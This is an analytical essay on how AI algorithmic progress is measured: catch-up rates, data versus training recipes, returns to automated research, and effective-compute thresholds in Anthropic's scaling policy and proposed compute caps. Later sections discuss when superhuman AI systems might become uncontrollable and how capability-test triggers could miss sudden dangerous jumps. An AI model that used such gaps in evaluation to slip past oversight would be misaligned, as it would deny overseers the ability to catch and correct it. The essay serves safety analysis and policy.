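A commenter on the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suspected that the result came from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. He thought their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any efficient model that matched them looked like a huge advance. When the author removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the estimates were too high, because newer models are more likely to have been optimised for the benchmarks and reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference. Asked how much the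 compute needed to match one recent model would fall over the next year, he chose about 13-fold, which the author also thought quite likely. They agreed that 3-fold is too low for catch-up progress.

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is reachable and may know roughly how the leader got there. A follower can also train on the leader's outputs, in which case some of its apparent efficiency comes from the leader's compute. The accounts record the follower's saving as software progress, even though the leader's earlier, larger run helped produce it.

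Measuring how much performance improves at fixed compute comes closer to answering the question about frontier models. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* did this for Alibaba's Qwen models. The gains were equivalent to multiplying compute by 1 to 10 each year, and the estimates were higher for comparisons over longer periods.

### Laboratories choose their own compute

Estimates from published models have a further problem, because nobody assigned compute to laboratories at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what this does to the fitted model of Ho and colleagues. Suppose, to keep the algebra short, that only the amount of training text $D$ limits a model. Then

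$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\epsilon,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $Y$ is the date, and $\epsilon$ is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that date. The yearly rate of software progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. Ho and colleagues couldn't observe $\epsilon$, so their model leaves it out.

Leaving it out does not bias the estimate if $\epsilon$ is uncorrelated with $D$. But a laboratory with unusually good methods may already be ahead of its rivals and see no need for a huge dataset. Models trained on little data then do surprisingly well, so the fit underestimates the value of data, attributes too much of the improvement to the passing of time, and overestimates software progress. If the best laboratories have both the best methods and the most data, the fit underestimates software progress instead. In Whitfill's simulations,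 a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when the correlation between $\epsilon$ and $D$ was −0.5 and as 16.5% when it was +0.5.

Whitfill compared two values of $\beta$ for a hint about the direction. Experiments that keep the method fixed and vary the data give about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. If Ho and colleagues' $\beta$ is nine times too small, then the rate $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$ is nine times too large, and the estimated yearly gain in data efficiency falls from about 2.5-fold to about 10%.

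Whitfill called this a first pass, and his equations imply that $\beta_{\text{year}}$ needs correcting too, because a fit that underestimates the effect of data also overestimates the effect of the calendar year. Correcting both makes estimated software progress negative if the datasets in the sample grew by more than about 12% a year, which they almost certainly did. Methods did not get worse between 2012 and 2023, so selection can't explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the size of the models in their sample. Whitfill's objection still makes their central figure unreliable, but it doesn't show that the true rate is nine times lower.

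Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing the method, the data and the compute themselves.

### Better data against better recipes

Ho found his own guess of a 10-fold efficiency gain each year hard to reconcile with how little the models had changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts and handles attention and word order differently, but these changes don't seem large enough to explain a million-fold gain.

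He thought better data was one likely explanation, and credited the researcher Beren Millidge with the best case for it. In 2019 developers trained on web pages with little curation. They now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend heavily on it, and Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Millidge pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He argued that the contribution of data is easy to miss because nobody releases a model of GPT-4's size trained on the kind of data that GPT-3 had.

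Millidge admitted that he was writing from experience, without detailed evidence. As a test, he proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute, and he said he would bet on the data.

An experiment from September 2026, mentioned in the last section for its finding that gains from data and from models are nearly independent, did almost exactly this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered collection. They trained the combinations from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, adjusting the size of the network to the amount of compute.

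They couldn't compare the models by loss because the models were trained on different text, so they used OLMES, the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| New recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| New data | 12 | 1.51 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The new data's compute multiplier was more than three times as large as the new recipe's, which supports Millidge. The claim that the two gains are independent holds better for test scores than for compute multipliers. At a fixed budget, adding one number for the recipe to one number for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the multipliers were independent too, the combined gain would be 12 × 3.7, or 44. The actual gain, which I converted from a yearly figure into the six-year total in the last row,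 was about a third of that, so a laboratory that already had the new data gained little compute efficiency from the new recipe.

The experimenters gave several reasons not to apply the ratio of 12 to 3.7 to the largest models. Small networks have little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a great deal, and filtering helps less as models grow (see "Does a multiplier keep its size as models grow?"). Much research on recipes also aims to make large runs possible at all, a benefit that small runs can't reveal. Large runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and a fix for these problems may be useless at 10¹⁹ FLOP but essential in the largest runs, which use about 50 million times more compute.

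The choice of test mattered too. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES consists of general questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently. The experiment also covered only pretraining, while a large part of recent progress came from reinforcement learning. The results are good evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small models on simple questions, but nobody has published a comparable grid for runs anywhere near the frontier.

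### GPT-2 for $73

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours on eight chips, which costs $73. That is about 600 times cheaper, seven years later. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggested a possible breakdown of the saving, shown below as shares on a logarithmic scale.

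| Source of the saving | Factor | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | Epoch AI's trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% | Byrnes's guess, partly from Gundlach and colleagues |
| Faster code and better use of chips | 2.5 | 14% | Byrnes's guess |
| Better data | 8 | 33% | Byrnes's guess |

Only the first factor comes from a measured trend. The other three have to multiply to 100, and many combinations would do that. For example, better algorithms could contribute a factor of 10, faster code 2.5 and data 4. Byrnes offered the numbers as a plausibility check on his view that learning algorithms have improved less than 10-fold since the transformer, and said he hadn't examined them closely.

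Byrnes published this breakdown seven months before the experiment on recipes and data. He guessed a factor of 5 for algorithms and 8 for data, while the factors in the experiment were 3.7 and 12. The products are similar, at 40 and 44, but the experiment's gain from both together was only about 15. If that held for nanochat too, faster code or some other source would have to account for a factor of nearly 7 instead of the 2.5 Byrnes guessed.

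The 600-fold saving also depends heavily on the unit. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of an operation, and faster code mostly gets more operations out of the same chips, but neither reduces the number of operations. On Byrnes's figures, the saving is therefore 40-fold in FLOP, or about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year in dollars.

### Counting the same chips twice

Byrnes suspected that a similar confusion had inflated Dario Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year. He thought Amodei's account of frequent multipliers implied a total multiplier of at least 3,000 over the seven or so years Amodei had worked on transformers, but he could find nothing close to that in published algorithms. He proposed that part of the total came from engineers' work on keeping chips busy, which a company's growth in compute already includes.

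His example concerns utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run uses. A company running at 60% buys more chips, which spend more time waiting for each other, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the code and get back to 60%, which someone at the company might well record as a compute multiplier of 1.5.

Suppose the company doubled its chips, raising its theoretical capacity from 100 units of computation a day to 200. It used 60 units before the purchase, 80 after it and 120 after the repair, so the compute it actually used doubled. A forecaster who multiplies the doubling in chips by 1.5 for the repair gets a threefold increase, because that calculation includes the repair but omits the earlier drop in utilization from 60% to 40%. Byrnes would count the repair as "more compute". He made the same point about new chips that can work with less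 precise numbers. Engineers have to adapt the training code to them, and if they claim the saving as algorithmic, it is counted under both software and hardware.

Gains of this kind also have a ceiling, since a company with 40% utilisation can improve it at most 2.5-fold. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed published figures for large training runs: 30% in 2019, 55% for the best run of 2024 and 39% for a run in 2025. If these figures are typical, engineers have done a great deal of work just to keep utilisation roughly level.

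It is less clear that Amodei made the mistake. Another commenter objected that Amodei's 4-fold rate was a guess for 2025, which doesn't commit him to the same rate in every earlier year. His figure can also be right as a measure in dollars that includes better hardware. The error arises when somebody multiplies it by the growth in computation. Byrnes, who noted that he has never trained a language model, remained unsure what Amodei had meant.

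### What it costs to find an idea

Compute and ideas may not be fully separate sources of progress. Researchers test ideas by training models, so some of the credit for a better method may belong to the compute used in those tests.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. GPT-3 later used almost 8,000 times as much for one training run. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a full model.

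About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible for researchers who never had more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. This suggests that many ideas need little compute, but the amount is growing. Leaving aside the innovations that needed almost none, the compute behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year. That is faster than chips became cheaper but slower than the 4.1-fold yearly growth in the compute of notable models. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028.

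Barnett recognised that the growth may only mean that researchers use whatever compute they have. His totals also leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and often the later runs that showed whether the idea worked at scale. They roughly measure the compute needed to make the discovery by someone who already knew what to try.

Testing ideas at scale may be the expensive part. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought points out that an improvement needs tests at many sizes if its multiplier changes with size, but only one test if the multiplier is constant. Some ideas can't be shown to work in small models at all. Ho suspects that RLHF and reasoning training would have been wasted on GPT-2, even though people could have thought of both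 at the time.

Economists ask how easily research effort can substitute for compute. If a laboratory can replace experiments with clever thinking, more or better researchers will keep finding improvements on a fixed set of chips. Otherwise, the extra researchers will have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily one replaces the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. That is a small sample, and they fitted two different models to it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to very fast software progress, but ultimately finds it unconvincing.

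*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. It models the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which had grown at a constant rate since 2019, as had compute. In the model, a slowdown in compute therefore slows both the move to larger runs and the improvement of algorithms. This is the strongest form of the causal reading, since compute gets some of the credit even for the ideas. But steady growth can't confirm the assumption, because compute and algorithms could both grow at constant rates whether or not one causes the other.

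Barnett's evidence suggests that compute was not essential for coming up with most published ideas, but Paino's and Ho's remarks suggest that it was essential for learning which ideas to trust in a large run. Both can be true. If they are, the credit for a method depends on whether we give it for inventing the method or for establishing that it works.

### Dividing a gain that depends on both

Data and recipes have no fixed shares of a joint gain, just as scaling up and switching to the transformer had none. I assume that the separate multipliers in the 2026 experiment, 12 for the data and 3.7 for the recipe, are both measured from the 2019 combination, and that the two changes together give a multiplier of about 15.

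| Order of adoption | Data | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12× (92%) | 1.25× (8%) |
| Recipe first | 4.1× (52%) | 3.7× (48%) |
| Average of the shares | 72% | 28% |

Whichever change comes first gets the credit for the overlap. The last row uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing winnings among players who earned them together. It gives each factor its average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could have arrived. This treats every factor alike and makes the shares add up to 100%, but the average is still a convention.

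Ho and colleagues used the same method to divide progress in predicting text among four factors: larger networks, more text, more efficient use of the network and more efficient use of the text. Four factors can arrive in 24 orders. Adding the first two factors together as "scaling" and the last two as "algorithms" gives these shares:

| From | To | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
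| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Algorithms seem to account for a shrinking share of the gain. Ho and colleagues thought the most likely reason was faster growth in spending on compute, since they saw no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed after the transformer.

The same paper also gives a different answer. If physical compute grew a million-fold and software progress multiplied effective compute by 22,000, compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The percentages in the table are instead shares of the fall in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and neither scale is the single right one. Both answers rely on the same kind of fitted model. The Shapley calculation also needs the model's predictions for combinations nobody trained, such as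 the methods of 2012 at the size of GPT-3. Ho has since written that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the efficiency gain from text to networks, so the split between the two kinds of efficiency is fragile.

Their estimate for the transformer has a related weakness. They put its multiplier at about 7 (95% interval 3 to 46), or roughly a fifth of all software progress from 2014 to 2023. They noted that this could be too low if the transformer also let developers use more compute productively. In that case the idea caused some of the scaling. If a developer trains a run ten times larger because the transformer makes it worthwhile, the gain depends on both the transformer and the extra compute, and removing either would remove most of it.

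### Whether better data is scaling

How much progress we attribute to scaling also depends on how we classify data. Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" includes cleaner data among the things being scaled, but Ho and colleagues count it as software progress.

Ho and colleagues' figures attribute 58% of the growth in effective compute to compute and the other 42% to software. If 72% of the software share came from data, as in the small experiment, data would account for 30% of the total growth and everything else for 12%. Scaling would then account for 58% of the growth if it means compute alone, or 88% if it also includes data. The exact shares mean little, because the experiment covered different years and used much smaller models.

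Whether a gain from data counts as scaling depends on how the developer got the data. Collecting more web pages is scaling, but of text rather than chips. A better filter is an idea, because somebody has to work out which pages help, and applying the rule takes little compute compared with a large training run. Paying more experts to write more examples also increases an input, in this case human work.

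Synthetic data is harder to classify. One commenter on Byrnes's post counted it as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce better data. His example was AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go entirely from games against itself. But a smaller model often learns from text generated by a larger one, and then, as with DistilBERT, the apparent saving depends on whether researchers count the larger model's compute. They could count the compute used to generate the data plus a share of the larger model's training compute, but choosing that share is another problem of dividing compute that serves several purposes.

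Practice tasks for reinforcement learning combine compute, data and ideas. People write the tasks, the model spends compute on attempting them, and the tasks were useless until someone invented a training method that could use them. The same commenter concluded that nobody can separate data from algorithms in this case, and no experiment with a fixed training method could do so.

Whatever we call it, there is a practical reason to keep data separate from compute. Most of the datasets in the 2026 experiment were different selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and better selection can't keep producing 12-fold gains from a fixed stock of pages. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) treats data as a separate input that could hold progress back, although its author expects it to slow very fast progress, not stop it. A forecaster who converts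 the 12-fold gain into compute and extends the trend is assuming that the supply of good text will keep growing as the supply of chips does.

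## What forecasts and safety rules assume when they count in effective compute

Researchers measure multipliers on existing models. Forecasters and safety teams then apply them to future training runs, and what they need from a multiplier depends on how they use it.

### Forecasts with a fixed target

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecast of transformative AI that follows the same plan as Cotra's and fits on one line. Transformative AI becomes possible in the first year $t$ in which

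$$A_t \times I_t \times F_t > T.$$

Here $I_t$ is the money a developer can spend on one training run, $F_t$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, $A_t$ is the compute multiplier of later algorithms, and $T$ is the compute the job would take with 2023 algorithms. The default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

The multiplier $A_t$ depends only on the year, so a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP as in one of 10³⁰. Epoch AI started from the rate for image classifiers and adjusted it using a poll of its own staff, which gave a rate of about 2.3-fold a year in the central case. It also capped the total gain, at about 160,000-fold in the median case. The forecast therefore allows for ideas running out, but not for ideas whose value depends on the size of the run.

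This matters less while compute keeps growing at its historical pace, because the measured software trend already includes any contribution from larger training runs. The forecast will be wrong if that pace changes, and in one much-discussed scenario compute stops growing altogether.

### Research that speeds itself up

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do all the research on AI. Better software makes them smarter or more numerous, so they improve the software faster, all without new chips. Whether the process accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

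Economists describe this with a parameter $r$, the returns to software research. Let $E$ be all the research effort to date and $A$ the efficiency of the software, measured as a compute multiplier. The usual model is

$$A = E^{\,r},$$

so doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency if $r$ is 1 and quadruples it if $r$ is 2. Suppose that software twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research a month. Effort then accumulates in proportion to $A$, which gives

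$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto E^{\,r}.$$

Solving this shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes compared with the one before.

| Returns to research, $r$ | Each doubling of efficiency takes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long |
| 1 | equally long |
| 2 | 0.7 times as long |

Progress keeps accelerating if $r$ is above 1, and continues but slows down if $r$ is below 1. With $r$ at 2 and a first doubling that takes six months, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in about 20 months, so it must stop applying at some point.

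The threshold for $r$ is 1 only if doubling $A$ doubles the research. Anson Ho, in his newsletter post for Epoch AI, notes that running more copies requires more efficient inference, which training efficiency doesn't measure. If doubling training efficiency instead multiplies research by $2^{\varphi}$, the condition for an explosion becomes $\varphi r > 1$. Forethought's earlier post on the size of an explosion assumed that software measured in copies doubles twice as fast as training efficiency, which makes $\varphi$ 2 and lowers the threshold for $r$ to 0.5.

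Published estimates of $r$ are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1. Ho thinks they need two corrections, one upward and one downward. The upward one is for the pace of software progress. The estimates assume that software improves 3-fold a year, but his best guess is 10-fold, and he expects the change to raise $r$ several-fold. The formula implies a smaller increase, of 2.1-fold, because $r$ is the growth rate of $\ln A$ divided by that of $\ln E$, and replacing 3 with 10 multiplies it by $\ln 10/\ln 3$. That would still raise an estimate of 0.8 to 1.7, above the threshold of 1.

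The opposite correction comes from scale dependence. If the multiplier $m$ depends on both the date and the size of the run $C$, its growth has two parts:

$$\frac{d\ln m}{dt} = \frac{\partial \ln m}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial \ln m}{\partial \ln C}\cdot\frac{d\ln C}{dt}.$$

The $\partial t$ term is what researchers add at a fixed run size. The rest is the value that existing ideas gain as runs grow, and it falls to zero when compute stops growing. Ho knows of no model of the explosion that separates the two, so existing models may count gains from larger runs as researchers' contributions.

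Forethought quantifies this effect with figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the multiplier over an LSTM reached 21,400 when compute grew as it actually did, but only 155 for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second. Cutting $r$ in the same proportion would bring the 1.7 back to about 0.9.

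The corrections nearly cancel by coincidence. Ho's 10-fold rate includes data and post-training, whereas the 155 covers only network design and how developers split compute between a larger network and more text. Most of the 155 also comes from the switch to transformers, which can't be repeated.

Forethought also gives a reason to raise the estimate. If larger runs make new kinds of improvement possible, the number of good ideas found so far is weak evidence of how many are available at the next scale. If an explosion began when developers could do runs of 10³² FLOP, there might be many algorithms to find that are useless at 10²⁷. Scale dependence therefore makes extrapolation from past progress less reliable, and the resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

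Ho concluded that an explosion is less likely than he had believed before studying the question, though he doesn't rule it out. Automated researchers might find methods that work very well at existing scale, or build better practice tasks for reinforcement learning, where the evidence for a compute bottleneck is weaker. He gave about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

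### What a tenfold increase buys

Ryan Greenblatt's median for the first year after full automation is higher, at six orders of magnitude. In his Redwood Research post *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he guessed that each tenfold increase in effective compute would give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone five above is at the very top.

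| | At full automation | Six orders of magnitude later |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running in parallel | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50× | 200× |
| Ability | About the tenth-best human AI researcher | About six standard deviations above the best humans |

The ability figure rests mainly on two comparisons. GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher on exams that people also take. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each gained about one more standard deviation on programming and mathematics contests, and each step probably took around ten times more reinforcement learning. Greenblatt also looked at the relationship between brain size and IQ, which suggested 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and at the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which suggested 2 to 4. Over six orders of magnitude,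 1 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase adds up to 6 to 36.

The calculation works only if effective compute is interchangeable with real compute. GPT-4 had about ten times GPT-3.5's training compute, so chips accounted for much of the gain on exams, but Greenblatt applies the resulting rate to a year when all the gains come from software. He also adds extra copies and speed on top of an ability gain that already uses up the whole tenfold increase. That works only if the new software reduces the compute needed to run models as well as to train them.

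He called the post more speculative than his usual work and checked the answer by counting in years instead. If a year of automated research produced five years of ordinary progress, and AI systems had recently taken two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers, they would advance by 2.5 more such gaps. At three standard deviations per gap, that is 7.5 standard deviations, close to the 7.2 from effective compute. But compute also grew during those two years, so this check relies on the same assumption.

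The conversion rate affects whether he thinks people could control such systems. He expects AI systems six standard deviations above the human range to be uncontrollable at that speed and scale. At four standard deviations, he thinks control might just be possible with substantial limits on speed and scale and a lot of human auditing. At his rate, less than two of the six orders of magnitude separate these cases.

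The rate for converting effective compute into standard deviations would no longer hold after a change of paradigm. In the hypothetical paradigm where doubling compute has the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase today, ten orders of magnitude counted in today's methods become about one. Greenblatt's rate gives 12 standard deviations for the ten, but a forecaster who applied it to the one order of magnitude in the new paradigm would expect only 1.2. The correct rate there would be about 12 standard deviations per tenfold increase, but nobody could know that before training models in the new paradigm at several sizes.

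### A trigger for new tests

Developers face a smaller version of this problem when they decide whether a model differs enough from the last one to need new tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2023) used effective compute to make this decision in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to match safeguards to its models' abilities. Anthropic promised to test models during training after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from later training and tools.

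Anthropic combined the factor of 4 with a safety buffer of 6. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at the ability level a model would reach with a sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous. If a model just avoided the warning at one test, its effective compute could grow almost 4-fold before the next, and it would still need 1.5 times as much to become dangerous.

| Version | When Anthropic owed new tests or analysis | What effective compute meant |
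|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every 4-fold increase, and every three months | Compute the model would have taken without improvements in technique |
| 2.2, May 2025 | A 4-fold increase, or six months of accumulated post-training gains | Factor by which the baseline model's training compute would have to grow for the same performance on relevant tasks |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any released model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | No definition |

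In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6-fold buffer. It had relied on rough predictions, and considered the risk minimal at a time when abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. The weak point of any buffer stated in effective compute is that it gives no protection if a dangerous ability appears suddenly within it.

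The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer has the 4-fold trigger. Version 3.0, from February 2026, probably dropped it, since the changelog describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and lists no removal of a trigger in later versions. Effective compute still appears in a footnote on automated research. Anthropic would consider its models to have crossed a threshold if AI progress doubled its pace for reasons that plausibly include automated research. If compute and algorithms each normally gave a 3-fold gain per year, or 9-fold together, the doubled pace would be about 81-fold a year. With compute still growing 3-fold, algorithms would have to contribute 27-fold.

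### How a developer would compute it

Anthropic described how it planned to measure effective compute in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), though it called the measurement an open research question. A developer could follow that plan in four steps:

1. Take the last fully tested model as the baseline, and draw its method's scaling curve on a weighted set of data from risky areas such as coding and science.
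2. During pretraining of the new model, measure its performance on the same data.
3. Read off the curve how much compute the baseline method would have needed for that performance.
4. Divide by the baseline model's training compute. If the result, $K$, is 4 or more, run the full tests.

With the usual curve for loss, $K$ equals the ratio of the old excess loss to the new one, raised to the power $1/a$. If the exponent $a$ is 0.1, a 4-fold increase corresponds to cutting excess loss by 13%. A developer who used Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 0.154 would count the same 13% cut as a 2.5-fold increase and skip the tests. The trigger is therefore unreliable if the exponent is poorly estimated.

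A method that outperforms anything the baseline could ever reach has no finite $K$, but any sensible reading of the rule would count it as more than 4. The dangerous step changes are those that the measurement misses. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so the figure left out later improvements, including those from reasoning training. For these it used a fixed time interval, since it had no better metric. Yet individual post-training techniques are usually equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, according to the survey by Davidson and colleagues. A single technique could exceed the trigger in the week after a full test, and the interval would not require another test for almost six months.

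Averaging can also hide a jump. Suppose a developer averages $K$ on a logarithmic scale over ten equally weighted datasets, and the new model's $K$ is 1,000 on one of them and 1 on the rest. The average is about 2, which is too low to trigger a test. Weighting the data towards dangerous skills helps only if the developer has guessed which skill will jump.

Anthropic had some protection against these failures. Its responsible scaling officer could order a full test at any time, and the tests included extra training and expert prompting to bring out hidden abilities. At the 9-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's footnote, effective compute takes more than seven months to quadruple, so the six-month rule would normally have applied first. Dropping the factor of 4 therefore made little difference in routine cases. But the new wording leaves Anthropic to judge what "significantly more capable" means,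 and outsiders have no number to check that judgement against.

### Limits in raw operations

Governments need a limit they can check. They can estimate raw operations from the number of chips and how long they ran, without choosing a reference method. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty that Forethought discusses, would cap all training runs at 10²⁴ operations.

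A fixed compute limit weakens as methods improve. The treaty proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold every year, so it would also prohibit research on better algorithms, though it admits this would normally be a bad idea. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, the 3-fold figure overstates what researchers could achieve with compute capped. The table shows how much the effective compute of the largest legal run would grow at the treaty's rate and at Forethought's slower rate for runs of fixed size.

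| Years after the cap | 3-fold a year | Doubling every 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9× | 4× |
| 5 | 243× | 25× |
| 10 | 59,000× | 600× |

At the slower rate, a cap alone gives several more years, and a ban on research adds less. But the 13-month figure comes from training runs a million times smaller than the cap and covers only pretraining, so the right-hand column is a rough guide at best.

Ho's post also compares two models much closer to the cap, GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which the treaty would allow. gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad knowledge test, and Ho's post puts the implied gain at 2-fold to 5-fold a year. That range includes the treaty's assumption, and its low end is close to Forethought's rate of 1.9-fold. Some of the gain may depend on larger models, which can generate training data for smaller ones. A worldwide cap would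 stop developers from training new larger models, but existing ones would remain, so smaller runs could keep catching up with them for some time.

Forethought accepts that these policy conclusions are weaker if the gains from reinforcement learning do not depend on scale, a question nobody has settled. Data filtering is also a problem for the argument, because its multiplier shrinks as compute grows and a cap on compute would keep developers in the range where filtering helps most.

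The same reasoning counts against the reverse policy of letting compute grow while slowing research. Forethought's example is AI 2040, a proposal that would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while reducing algorithmic progress. Forethought calls scale dependence "moderate evidence" that such a policy would fail, because larger runs make good ideas easier to notice. Delay could also make a discovery more disruptive, since an idea worth 3 times the compute today might be worth 100 times if first tried later in a much larger run.
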